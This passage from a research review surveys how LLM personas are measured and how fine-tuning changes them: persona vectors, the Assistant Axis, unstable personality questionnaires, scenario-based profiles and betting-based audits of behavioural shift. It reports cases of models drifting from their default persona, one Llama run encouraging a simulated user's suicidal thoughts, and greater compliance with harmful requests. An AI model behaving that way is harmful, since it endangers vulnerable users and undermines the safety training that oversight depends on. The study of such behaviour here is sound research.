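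Fixed directions make the checkpoints comparable, but fine-tuning might change what a direction represents. A projection onto the old sycophancy vector would still produce a number even if that direction no longer represented sycophancy in the trained model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a map of traits still holds after fine-tuning. One encouraging result is that where the standard method failed to find a direction in a model, a vector from a related fine-tuned version worked.

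### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as analyst, jester and ghost. Each role had five system prompts and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. An LLM judge identified the responses in which the model took on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from those responses to get the role's vector.

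The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The first direction was very similar in all three models. It had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other, and the model's default persona was very close to the consultants' end. On the next nine directions, the default persona was far from both ends.

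This suggested a simpler measure, the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues defined as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over all fully adopted roles. When they steered base models along the axis, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms. So at least part of the axis comes from pre-training, as the persona selection model predicts. This support for the model isn't fully independent, because Jack Lindsey co-authored it, the persona vectors paper and this study.

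The study of drift used conversations of up to 15 turns in which another language model played the user, with 100 conversations on each type of subject. The models stayed close to their default persona when they helped with code or writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved steadily away from it. In one case, Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

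The user's latest message mattered more than the model's previous position on the axis. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last response. Much of the drift may therefore be a reaction to users' messages becoming more emotional, rather than the gradual loss of character that the word "drift" suggests.

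Earlier responses still have some influence. In a small preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored activations of Qwen's past responses along the Assistant Axis, in a conversation where it had come to speak as a conscious being. When they asked who it was, Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times after it, although the text of the conversation was the same.

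Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts harmful behaviour. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions, recorded the model's position during its answers, and followed each answer with one of 440 harmful requests. Models complied more often the further they were from the default persona, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, which means that position explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complied more often, so distance alone can't distinguish a good character from a bad one.

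An intervention gives stronger evidence that the axis matters. Lu and colleagues set a minimum value, τ, for the model's projection onto the axis. If an activation h fell below it, they raised h just enough to reach the minimum:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

This led Qwen and Llama to give nearly 60% fewer harmful responses to prompts that impose a malicious persona, without reducing their performance on four tests of ability. None of the models in the study was a frontier model, and none used reasoning.

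### When the directions form and which training changes them

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors of evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B. Because a base model doesn't follow system prompts, they described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do with, for example, a neighbour's lost wallet.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vectors at the end of pre-training, but they could already steer the finished chat model. Traits developed at different speeds. The evil vector was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. The main findings also held in a second model, Apertus-8B, although most of its earlier evil vectors hardly worked on the chat version.

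The researchers then measured how strongly the vectors steered the model after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impoliteness vector's effect, which fits the polite style of its example answers. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened at the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made little further difference.

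In this model, a trait related to tone changed at a stage where a trait closer to stance did not. This is some evidence against a close link between the two. However, the experiment measured how strongly steering affected the models, and a model that is harder to steer towards rudeness isn't necessarily more polite by default.

How a model learns from its data can matter as much as the training stage. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on the same tasks. They measured persona drift with a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and calculated how likely the model was to choose answers typical of each trait.

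The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on mathematics problems. With little training, the drift was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, the scores had clearly risen with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting. They did not rise significantly with either of two other methods. One penalises the model for moving away from the original model's token probabilities. The other, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), combines imitation of good answers with comparisons between good and bad ones.

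Part of the difference may be that the model learned less with some methods. After training on 800,000 tokens, it solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems with ORPO, compared with 73.5% with inoculation prompting. Training with ORPO and DPO also used examples of unsafe answers to avoid, so the training data weren't identical.

The results are hard to explain with the persona selection model, because correct answers to mathematics problems are little evidence of a narcissistic character. Measures of toxicity, gender bias and truthfulness stayed largely stable, so the fine-tuned model hadn't become worse in general. But the questionnaire relies on self-report, and training on short, definite answers might have changed how the model fills in questionnaires without changing much else.

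### Character or manner of speech?

A persona vector captures everything that differs consistently between two sets of responses. If the evil responses are also shorter, ruder and more dramatic, the vector includes those differences. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that bullet points, formal tone and informal tone were among the easiest properties to steer in both models it covers. Finding a direction that changes a model's behaviour therefore doesn't show that the direction represents character.

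The Assistant Axis has the same problem. Steering Llama and Gemma far from the default Assistant persona produced mystical, poetic prose. Requests for a particular voice in creative writing also moved the models away from the Assistant, as did distressed messages. A novelist who asks for rougher, more ironic prose might therefore appear to cause persona drift, even though the model is only doing as asked.

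Two findings partly answer this objection. First, the vectors also change the substance of responses. Lu and colleagues prompted Llama to play an eco-extremist, and when they steered it towards the Assistant, its suggestions changed from vandalism and cyber attacks to boycotts and reports to regulators. Second, the vectors work across different kinds of text. An evil vector that Moskvoretskii and colleagues took from narration raised the evil score of dialogue by 25.5 points, from a baseline of about 1. A direction that encoded only the style of narration would be unlikely to do that.

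Researchers can also average out the speech habits of individual characters. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) gave characters graded scores on five personality traits, averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, and fitted a line through the averages. This does not remove a way of speaking that most extraverts share.

Supporters of the character view may not want to separate manner from opinions in a vector, because they think the two belong together in a character. To them, a vector that combines the two is accurate. But researchers can't use such a vector to test whether tone and stance change together, because it combines them from the start. For a fairer test, they could calculate one vector from pairs of answers that give the same advice in different tones, and another from pairs that give different advice in the same tone. They could also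 derive directions from a model's stated reasons instead of its responses.

Fine-tuning also changes a model's activations in partly the same way whatever trait it teaches. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base separately for each of 24 traits and recording how its activations changed on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of changes had a positive cosine similarity, largely because of one shared direction that made up about half the size of each change. A projection can therefore appear to show a change of trait when the model has only moved in this shared direction. Comparing the model with one fine-tuned on neutral data, as Kaplan did with correct medical advice, would help to separate the two.

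### Steering, fine-tuning and gateway features

Steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, shows that the vector can influence behaviour. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and might produce similar behaviour through a different mechanism. Beckmann and Butlin reply that some common fine-tuning techniques can add the same list of numbers to the activations every time the model runs. If that list is a multiple of a persona vector, fine-tuning and steering are the same operation. This shows that fine-tuning can work like steering, but doesn't show that it usually does.

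Evidence from fine-tuned models is more persuasive. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o versions that became broadly misaligned after narrow training. The researchers identified an internal feature that was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Turning this feature down suppressed the misaligned behaviour. The researchers intervened on models that fine-tuning had already changed, so the result shows that the change depended at least partly on a feature from pre-training.

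*Personality Vector* (2025) offers weaker support. It reports a cosine similarity above 0.90 between the activations of a model prompted to have a personality and one fine-tuned to have it. However, both models were answering the same questionnaire, so their activations would probably have been similar anyway.

Beckmann and Butlin combine this evidence in their gateway-feature hypothesis, which holds that a persona vector is a single direction controlling access to many patterns of behaviour already present in the weights. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, then asked it whom it would invite to dinner, and its answer was Hitler. Training on file deletion can't have taught the model about dinner guests, so the connection between the two behaviours must already have existed, and fine-tuning made it accessible.

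Steering towards a persona works best in a narrow band of layers near the middle of the network and has almost no effect in the late layers. This also fits the hypothesis, because a direction that selects a course of action early on should have little effect later. If it only adjusted the wording of a finished answer, steering in the late layers should still have some effect.

Most of this evidence concerns the direction for evil, which is unusually dramatic. The study of 24 fine-tuned traits gives less reason to expect that a single direction controls each trait. If it did, training for opposite traits should move a model in opposite directions. But even after the researchers removed the direction shared by all the fine-tuned models, the directions for behavioural opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits.

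Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a persona, a stable set of dispositions, from a role, which can be a superficial performance on top of it, so they don't expect every change of manner to change the underlying character. They cite work in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model in which researchers had induced the character more deeply did not. Both might sound equally menacing. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would need to tell a role from a persona before looking at the refusals, for example by measuring the model's position along a persona vector chosen in advance.

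## The view that the profile depends on how the model is asked

Fine-tuning can change a model's style or character only if the model had one to begin with. Much of the evidence that models have stable personalities comes from questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and a model's answers to these can change when researchers reorder the options or reword the instructions. Some researchers therefore think the questionnaire produces much of the personality it appears to measure. If they are right, a change in a model's score after fine-tuning might only mean that the model now reacts differently to the form of the questions.

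### How researchers give a model a personality test

Most of these tests measure the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) used a version with 300 statements, 60 for each trait. The model rates each statement, such as "I am the life of the party", on a five-point scale for how well it applies.

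Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so researchers reverse those ratings before averaging. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, put ratings from several questionnaires on a common scale from 0 to 100:

item score = 100 × (rating − lowest rating) ÷ (highest rating − lowest rating)

For a reversed statement, they subtract the result from 100. Suppose a model rates "Keeps things neat and tidy" 4 out of 5 and "Leaves a mess, doesn't clean up" 2 out of 5. These ratings convert to 75 and 25. Reversing the second gives 75 as well, so the model scores 75 for organisation. A model that answered 4 to both would score 50 and appear moderately organised, even though it had only repeated a number. On a questionnaire with few reversed statements, the same habit would produce an extreme score.

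### Rewording the questions and reordering the options

Gupta and colleagues gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models the same statements in three formats taken from earlier studies. One format listed options A to E after the statement, another listed options 1 to 5 before it, and the third had no list and asked for a number, with 1 for agree and 5 for disagree. They set the temperature close to zero so that sampling would add little variation. A model's scores often differed greatly between formats, and in most comparisons the differences were statistically significant for every trait.

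These formats differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. "Very accurate" and "very much like me" may not mean quite the same thing. A cleaner experiment kept the wording and reversed the order of the options or the direction of the number scale. The scores changed again, although earlier studies had found that these reversals don't change people's scores.

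Earlier researchers judged such tests reliable after having one model, PaLM, answer them while adopting many different personas. Gupta and colleagues object that this is like validating a test on one person who pretends to be many people.

Larger models give steadier answers, but their answers still depend on how the questions are asked. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested models with between 1 billion and more than 600 billion weights. They used a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They asked the questions one at a time in 250 random orders, and left the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. The temperature was zero, so the variation came mainly from the order of the questions.

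In models with over 400 billion weights, the standard deviation of the answers to a question was still above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model has a standard deviation of 0.3 if it answers 4 in nine of ten question orders and 5 in the other. This variation is modest for a single question, and averaging about nine questions per trait would reduce it further if the answers varied independently. They may not, because an unusual early answer can influence later ones.

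The larger models also scored higher on agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, often outside the range typical of people. Ratings at the end of the scale have less room to vary, which may explain some of the larger models' extra stability.

Tosato and colleagues also wrote 100 paraphrases of each question and compared answers with and without the earlier conversation. Keeping the conversation made models with fewer than 50 billion weights less consistent but the four larger models more consistent. This may be because a larger model treats its earlier answers as a description of its character and continues in the same way. If so, its consistency comes partly from the conversation, and a different first answer might have led to a different personality.

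Reasoning before answering usually made the answers more variable, even though most models for which the researchers had probabilities became more confident in each answer. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes different justifications on different runs, which lead to different answers. The answer may be almost certain once the model has written its reasons, but that certainty doesn't reliably predict its answer on the next run.

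Tosato and colleagues tested whether answers vary because questions about human experience make little sense for a computer program. They rewrote the questionnaires for language models, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The answers varied about as much as before, so unsuitable questions can't fully explain the variation.

### What a consistency score counts

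Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared seven kinds of change to a prompt in four families of models. They used political and value surveys instead of personality tests, and added multiple-choice tests of knowledge for comparison. They defined consistency for each question as:

consistency = number of times the most common answer appeared ÷ number of variants of the question

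If a model answers "agree" to three of four variants, its consistency is 0.75. The table gives the averages for five of the changes.

| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order of the options** | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.407 |
| **Labels of the options** | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.799 |
| **Layout** | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.808 |
| **Paraphrase** | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.913 |
| **Near-synonyms** | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.936 |

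The averages of 0.407 and 0.913 combine facts and opinions, so the column for opinions is a better guide to surveys of a model's views. On the opinion questions, the most common answer appeared in 89% of the paraphrased versions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models answer surveys arbitrarily. But these paraphrases reworded the instructions, and rewording the statement itself, as Tosato and colleagues did, is a harder test.

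The lowest possible score depends on the number of variants. A model that chose at random among four options would average 0.625 with two variants and approach 0.25 with many. Scores for different kinds of change are therefore comparable only if the numbers of variants are similar.

The result for option order also depends on whether the researchers counted letters or meanings. Suppose four options rotate through positions A to D, and a model chooses "agree" every time. Its consistency is 1 if meanings are counted, but 0.25 if letters are. Kamal and colleagues' section on normalising answers describes translating substituted labels back to the originals, but doesn't mention doing the same for shuffled opinion options. The low score on factual questions is also surprising, because a model that knows an answer should usually choose it in any position. The drop to 0.407 is therefore uncertain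 evidence of how far a model's opinions depend on the order of the options.

Consistency also varied by model. Qwen was more consistent than the others when the options were reordered. A model could be consistent under one kind of change but not another, so a single robustness score would hide that difference.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Even a perfectly repeatable score would be of little use if it were unrelated to what the model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that instruction tuning made models' Big Five scores 40% less variable, then tested whether those scores predicted behaviour. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model was told that some cards would win points and others would lose them, then chose how many to turn over. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral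 dilemma, then was given it again with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction psychologists would expect in people, compared with 50% by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of its associations were in the expected direction.

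This standard is demanding. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people's self-reports correlated with their behaviour at only 0 to 0.2. Han and colleagues also looked for associations across repeated runs of each model, but a tuned model's trait scores may vary too little between runs to predict anything. A model's traits could also be consistently related to its behaviour in a pattern that differs from the human one.

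An experiment by Han and colleagues avoids the problem of too little variation, because prompting models with personas changed their scores a great deal. An agreeable persona sharply raised self-reported agreeableness, but sycophancy only weakly and inconsistently predicted whether a model had received the prompt. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the questionnaire scores without reliably changing risk-taking in the card game.

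Sycophancy is only one form of agreeableness, since a person can be kind without giving in. Even so, a researcher who used only the questionnaire would have reported a large personality change and missed that the model's behavior in these tasks did not change. The same caution applies to studies that use a questionnaire to measure persona drift after fine-tuning, such as Vennemeyer and colleagues' comparison of six training methods.

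Training might instil a personality more deeply than a prompt does. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on about 2,100 essays by people with known Big Five profiles. Each trait was marked as high or low, giving 32 possible profiles. In testing, a model wrote an essay and then answered a personality questionnaire. Fine-tuning reduced the variation in questionnaire answers by about 15% to 33%, but no model matched the complete target profile in more than 3 of the 32 cases. Guessing would match one on average. In the main comparison, the only model to reach 3 had not been fine-tuned.

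The test for a complete profile requires all five traits to be right. A model that got each trait right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would pass in only about 8% of cases, or two or three out of 32. A small improvement on single traits might therefore not show up in these results.

The prompts also told each model which traits to show, so the test measured how well the model followed that instruction as well as what it had learned from the essays. Rajput and colleagues describe the reduced variation as variation across the 32 profiles, and a model that answered much the same way whichever profile was requested would vary very little. The fine-tuned models may have become less responsive to the requested profile instead of acquiring steadier personalities.

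### Measuring choices in scenarios

Liu and colleagues accept that questionnaires are a poor way to measure models, but argue that models have reproducible tendencies that other methods can find. They tested this with 3,200 scenarios, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and the researchers reviewed. The scenarios cover 20 patterns of behaviour, including organisation, financial risk, yielding to pressure and sincerity. Each pattern has 40 scenarios for each of four kinds of interaction, in which the model makes its own choice, advises on everyday life, advises on a task, or carries out a task.

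In one scenario, about thirty spice jars are jumbled together in a kitchen cabinet. Option A is to leave them and rummage for what is needed, and option B is to arrange them alphabetically. Each option comes with an attractive reason, so neither is obviously right. The model's score for a pattern is the percentage of scenarios in which it chooses the option that counts towards that pattern.

To test whether the results were reproducible, Liu and colleagues randomly split each group of 40 scenarios in half and calculated a profile from each half. The two profiles correlated at 0.933 on average. Shorter tests are noisier, so they also estimated a correlation of 0.963 for full-length tests, using the formula 2r ÷ (1 + r), where r is the correlation between halves. The halves contain different scenarios, so the agreement can't come from a model repeating its answer to one question.

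Profiles from different kinds of interaction were less alike. For the same model, they correlated at 0.76 on average, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97. The average was 0.89 between the two kinds of advice, but 0.63 between the model's own choices and tasks it carried out. On a single pattern, a model's highest and lowest scores across the four kinds differed by 23.4 points on average. Some of this difference is noise, because even if a model had a fixed 20% chance of choosing an option, the highest and lowest scores from four sets of 40 scenarios would differ by about 13 points.

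Questionnaire scores differed from the scenario scores by 22.7 points on average, and by at least 25 points in about a third of comparisons. But the two kinds of score measure different quantities. A model that gave every statement describing a tidy person 4 out of 5, and every statement describing an untidy one 2, would score 75 on the questionnaire. If it chose the tidy option in every scenario, it would score 100 on the scenarios, a gap of 25 points even though the answers don't contradict each other.

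The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset. Models often appeared much more impulsive in the questionnaire than in the scenarios. The questionnaire's scale might explain part of this. It runs from 1 for strong agreement to 4 for strong disagreement, while the other agreement scales in the study give higher numbers to stronger agreement. A model that overlooked this might answer 1 to deny acting without thinking, and receive the most impulsive score possible.

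The scenarios have a similar weakness. Option A is always the riskier one, and option B the more cautious, controlled or honest one. A model that habitually chose B would therefore appear careful and honest. It would also appear to have a detailed profile, because choosing B raises the score on seven patterns and lowers it on the other thirteen.

The effect could be large. Without any intervention, seven of the models chose B about 79% of the time on average. If a model chose B at that rate regardless of content, it would score about 79 on seven patterns and 21 on thirteen, and its two halves would correlate at about 0.90. A correlation of 0.933 therefore can't rule out a strong preference for B, though the real models may still have responded to the content. Researchers could test for this preference by swapping the options in half of the scenarios.

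Scores can also be reproducible without being distinctive. If all models are cautious about ethics but willing to disagree with a friend, the profiles of two different models will correlate too. To show that a profile is specific to one model, researchers would have to find that its two halves resemble each other more than they resemble the halves of another model's profile.

Liu and colleagues included two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one fine-tuned on good medical data and the other on bad, to test whether the scenarios detect changes caused by training. Their discussion of the results doesn't compare the two versions, so it doesn't show whether the profiles are sensitive to fine-tuning.

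### Directions from reasons and from responses

Persona vectors usually come from a model's responses, so they also capture how the model expresses a trait. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by using reasons instead. They had Claude write a separate set of scenarios, each with two opposing actions and a reason for each action. For example, the reason for leaving something untidy might be that the person likes to improvise. They then calculated one direction from the model's activations over the reasons and another from its activations over the responses. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37.

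Across seven models and 20 patterns, the models chose the riskier option 21.3% of the time without steering, 82.7% when the researchers added the direction from reasons, and 9.6% when they subtracted it. These directions came from scenarios about the model's own choices, but they also worked when the models gave advice or carried out tasks. So part of what controls these choices seems to be common to all four kinds of interaction. However, creating such a tendency by steering doesn't show that an unsteered model already has it.

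Directions from responses could produce the same choice for a different reason. In a scenario about groceries, both kinds of direction led Llama-3.1-8B to leave the food in the bags. With the direction from reasons, the model explained that this felt spontaneous and flexible, but with the direction from responses, it wrote that it wasn't in the mood to unpack and that searching later was no big deal. Liu and colleagues call this trait drift, because the model makes the intended choice but expresses a different trait.

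The comparison relies largely on paired examples like this one, and it favours the directions from reasons. Those directions come from text that states the right motive, so steering along them is likely to make the model state that motive. Stated reasons also have their own style, and a model may choose for reasons other than those it gives.

Further tests on Llama-3.1-8B show that a model's choice can reveal little about the pattern behind it. When Liu and colleagues steered the model with the direction for the pattern they were testing, its choices shifted by 77.9 percentage points between subtracting and adding the direction. Directions for other patterns, almost at right angles to the correct one, shifted choices by 42.8 points. Random directions of the same size shifted them by only 9.1 points, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the effect. In one scenario, the direction for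 sensation seeking made the model leave a collection of recipes scattered, because looking for them would be a treasure hunt. If organisation were scored by choices, this would lower the score.

### What instability shows

Unstable scores could mean that the instrument is poor, that the tendency depends on the situation, or that the model has no tendency of its own. These explanations predict different results.

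| | Same situation, new wording or option order | Different kind of interaction | Independent test of the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor instrument** | Scores change | Scores change unpredictably | Better tests agree with each other |
| **Tendency depends on the situation** | Scores stay much the same | Scores change in a repeatable way | Tests agree within each kind of interaction |
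| **No tendency** | Scores change | Scores change unpredictably | Tests agree only on what all models have in common |

Changing the wording or order of a questionnaire can't show whether the questionnaire is poor or the model lacks the tendency it is meant to measure, because the scores would change in either case. The studies of wording and order therefore give good reason to distrust questionnaires, but much less reason to conclude that there is nothing to measure. The weak connection between self-reports and behaviour doesn't settle the question either, since a model's self-reports could be inaccurate even if it behaves consistently.

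An independent test could separate the explanations. Researchers could write two unrelated sets of scenarios and give them to several models in each kind of interaction, with the options in both orders. For each pattern, they would subtract the models' average score from each model's score to remove what the models have in common. If a model's remaining scores differed between kinds of interaction but agreed across the two sets within each kind, the model would have a tendency that depends on the situation. If the remaining scores didn't agree across the sets at all, even with the options in the same order, there would be no evidence of a tendency particular to that model.

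Existing results suggest both that the questionnaires are poor and that models' tendencies depend on the situation. Two kinds of advice correlate more strongly with each other than the models' own choices do with tasks, as one would expect if the situation matters, but the fixed positions of options A and B make this tentative. The claim that models have no tendencies is harder to reconcile with the small differences Kaplan found between two runs of the same model. However, both runs used the same questions, and a model can answer the same questions consistently without having a trait that extends to new ones.

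Even if a profile depends on the questions, researchers can still detect the effect of fine-tuning by giving both models the same questions. That comparison alone can't show that the change would appear with other questions. Researchers could check this by testing the two medical versions of Llama on two separately written sets of scenarios, with the options in either order. If training on bad advice changed the same patterns each time, neither the order of the options nor the wording of one set could explain the change.

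## The view that change can be tested without a theory of identity

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning changed a model's answers without deciding whether those answers express a style, a character or a reaction to the questions. On this view, they should establish that two models' answers differ by more than chance before interpreting the difference. People who disagree about what a model's answers express could then still agree on whether the answers have changed.

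Much of this work comes from auditing. A company that keeps fine-tuning a model may want to know whether the training has affected unrelated behaviour. A regulator that has certified a model may want to check that a provider still serves that model through its API, which other programs use to send prompts and receive answers. The regulator can't inspect the weights, so the tests use only prompts and answers.

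These tests start from a null hypothesis, usually that the two models don't differ, and researchers reject it when the data would be very unlikely if it were true. The significance level, α, is the largest acceptable chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, and is commonly set at 0.05. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, so a negative result is weak evidence that the models don't differ unless the power was high.

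### Behavioural shift auditing

Behavioural shift auditing is Richter and colleagues' name for detecting changes in a model's behaviour over time. In their method, the original model and the new one answer the same prompts, and each answer is scored for one property, such as toxicity. Each model's scores form its behaviour distribution. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions is no greater than a tolerance, ε. Setting ε to 0 tests for any change, while a higher value allows changes too small to matter.

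The method measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary bettor who bets that the models differ. A small neural network, φ, decides each bet. It learns from earlier batches of prompts which scores are typical of each model, and gives every possible score a number between −0.5 and 0.5, with higher numbers for scores more typical of the original model. If the original model scores b on a prompt and the new model scores b′, the bettor's wealth changes by this factor:

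factor = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) ÷ exp(ε)

The betting score of a batch is the product of the factors over that batch. The wealth starts at 1, and each new batch multiplies it by that batch's betting score. The test rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α.

Suppose ε is 0 and the network has learned to score mild answers 0.1 and toxic answers −0.1. If the original model's answer is mild and the new model's is toxic, the factor is 1.2. In the opposite case it is 0.8, and if both answers are mild or both are toxic, it is 1. Two identical models would produce the 1.2s and 0.8s equally often, so the average factor would be 1. If the new model is more toxic, the 1.2s outnumber the 0.8s, and the wealth grows if the majority is large enough.

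Dividing by exp(ε) removes the advantage that a permitted difference would give the bettor. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the distributions as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average factor before division is at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is never more than exp(ε), the average after division is at most 1.

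### Why the test can stop at any time

Conventional tests are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which researchers test 100 participants, find no significant result, then collect more data and test again. Each new test could produce a significant result by chance, so the overall rate of false alarms can rise above 5%.

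A betting test avoids this problem because the bettor can't expect to profit when the null hypothesis is true. A bettor who starts with 1 then has an expected wealth of at most 1, however long the betting goes on. The probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, because a bettor who reached 20 more often than that and stopped there would have an average wealth above 1. This limit holds whenever the test stops, so a researcher can check the result after each batch and stop when the evidence is sufficient. Each bet must be fixed before its scores are known, so the network is trained only on earlier batches.

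In this invented example, α is 0.05, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Each batch has 100 prompts and a betting score of 1.35 before allowing for tolerance. A tolerance of 0.001 per prompt divides each batch's score by exp(0.1), which reduces it to about 1.22.

| Batches | Wealth with no tolerance | Wealth with a tolerance of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
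| 10 | **20.1** | 7.4 |
| 14 | – | 16.5 |
| 15 | – | **20.1** |

The test detects the change at the tenth batch without a tolerance and at the fifteenth with one. If the tolerance were 0.003, the wealth would hardly grow, and the test would need more than 28,000 batches. In practice the scores vary between batches, so the stopping point varies too.

A tolerance can hide a larger change than its value suggests, because variable gains increase wealth more slowly than steady gains with the same average. Suppose each bet is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40%. The average gain is 5%, but a win followed by a loss leaves 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original wealth. Betting a quarter as much gives the fastest growth, with a win and a loss together multiplying wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, and a tolerance of only 0.01 per bet would cancel that growth. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually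 detects any change beyond the tolerance, provided the network finds bets that make the wealth grow fast enough. With noisy scores, such bets may not exist for a change just above the tolerance.

### Detecting a rise in toxicity

Richter and colleagues tested the method on Llama3, Gemma and Mistral chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 50,000 unsafe answers to weaken its safety training, saving ten checkpoints during the process. The models then continued prompts from a dataset designed to elicit toxic text, and a scoring tool called Perspective API estimated what share of readers would find each continuation toxic.

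With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original model almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They ran this comparison only 24 times per model, so a single false alarm would make the rate 4.2%. The mathematical argument is therefore a better reason to trust the 5% limit.

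The same applies to their comparison of the betting test with a conventional test repeated after every batch. The conventional test gave two false alarms in 24 runs for two of the models and none for the third, while the betting test gave one for one model and none for the others. The difference is in the direction theory predicts, but the numbers are too small to show much on their own.

### Choosing a tolerance

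For an audit with a tolerance, the researchers fine-tuned five versions of Llama3 on ordinary tasks instead of unsafe answers. They trained each version on three randomly chosen kinds of task, such as translation or mathematics. All five became more toxic on average. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a separate version trained to refuse less.

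The researchers set the lowest tolerance, 0.0038, to the distance between Llama3 and the same model with its temperature and other sampling settings changed. At this tolerance, the test detected all five versions in every run. It detected them less often as the researchers raised the tolerance towards 0.076, the distance between Llama3 and the version that refused less. At the highest tolerances, the results were consistently negative.

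A second audit shows how hard it is to choose a suitable tolerance. The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, a score based on overlap with a reference translation, and set the tolerance to the change caused by adding example translations to the prompt. For Llama3 with 8 billion weights, this gave a tolerance of 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly every run after 100 prompts. The examples helped the version with 70 billion weights much more, so the same rule gave a tolerance of 0.0604, about eight times as large. The test didn't distinguish that version from a larger Aya model after 600 prompts.

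Later research has looked for ways to use fewer scored answers. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a betting test that samples some prompts more often than others. The test predicts the label of every prompt and corrects these predictions with the labels it collects, dividing each correction by the prompt's relative chance of selection so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the estimate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows, however, that when some questions are very unlikely to be sampled, the test remains valid only with smaller bets, which can make evidence accumulate more slowly.

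### Comparing whole texts

A test based on toxicity scores can't detect a change that leaves toxicity alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the texts themselves, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel, which is a rule for calculating how similar two texts are. If P and Q are the two models:

MMD = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

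If the models write alike, two texts from different models are as similar on average as two from the same model, and the MMD is 0. To judge whether a positive value could be due to chance, researchers can shuffle the texts between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups give an MMD at least as large.

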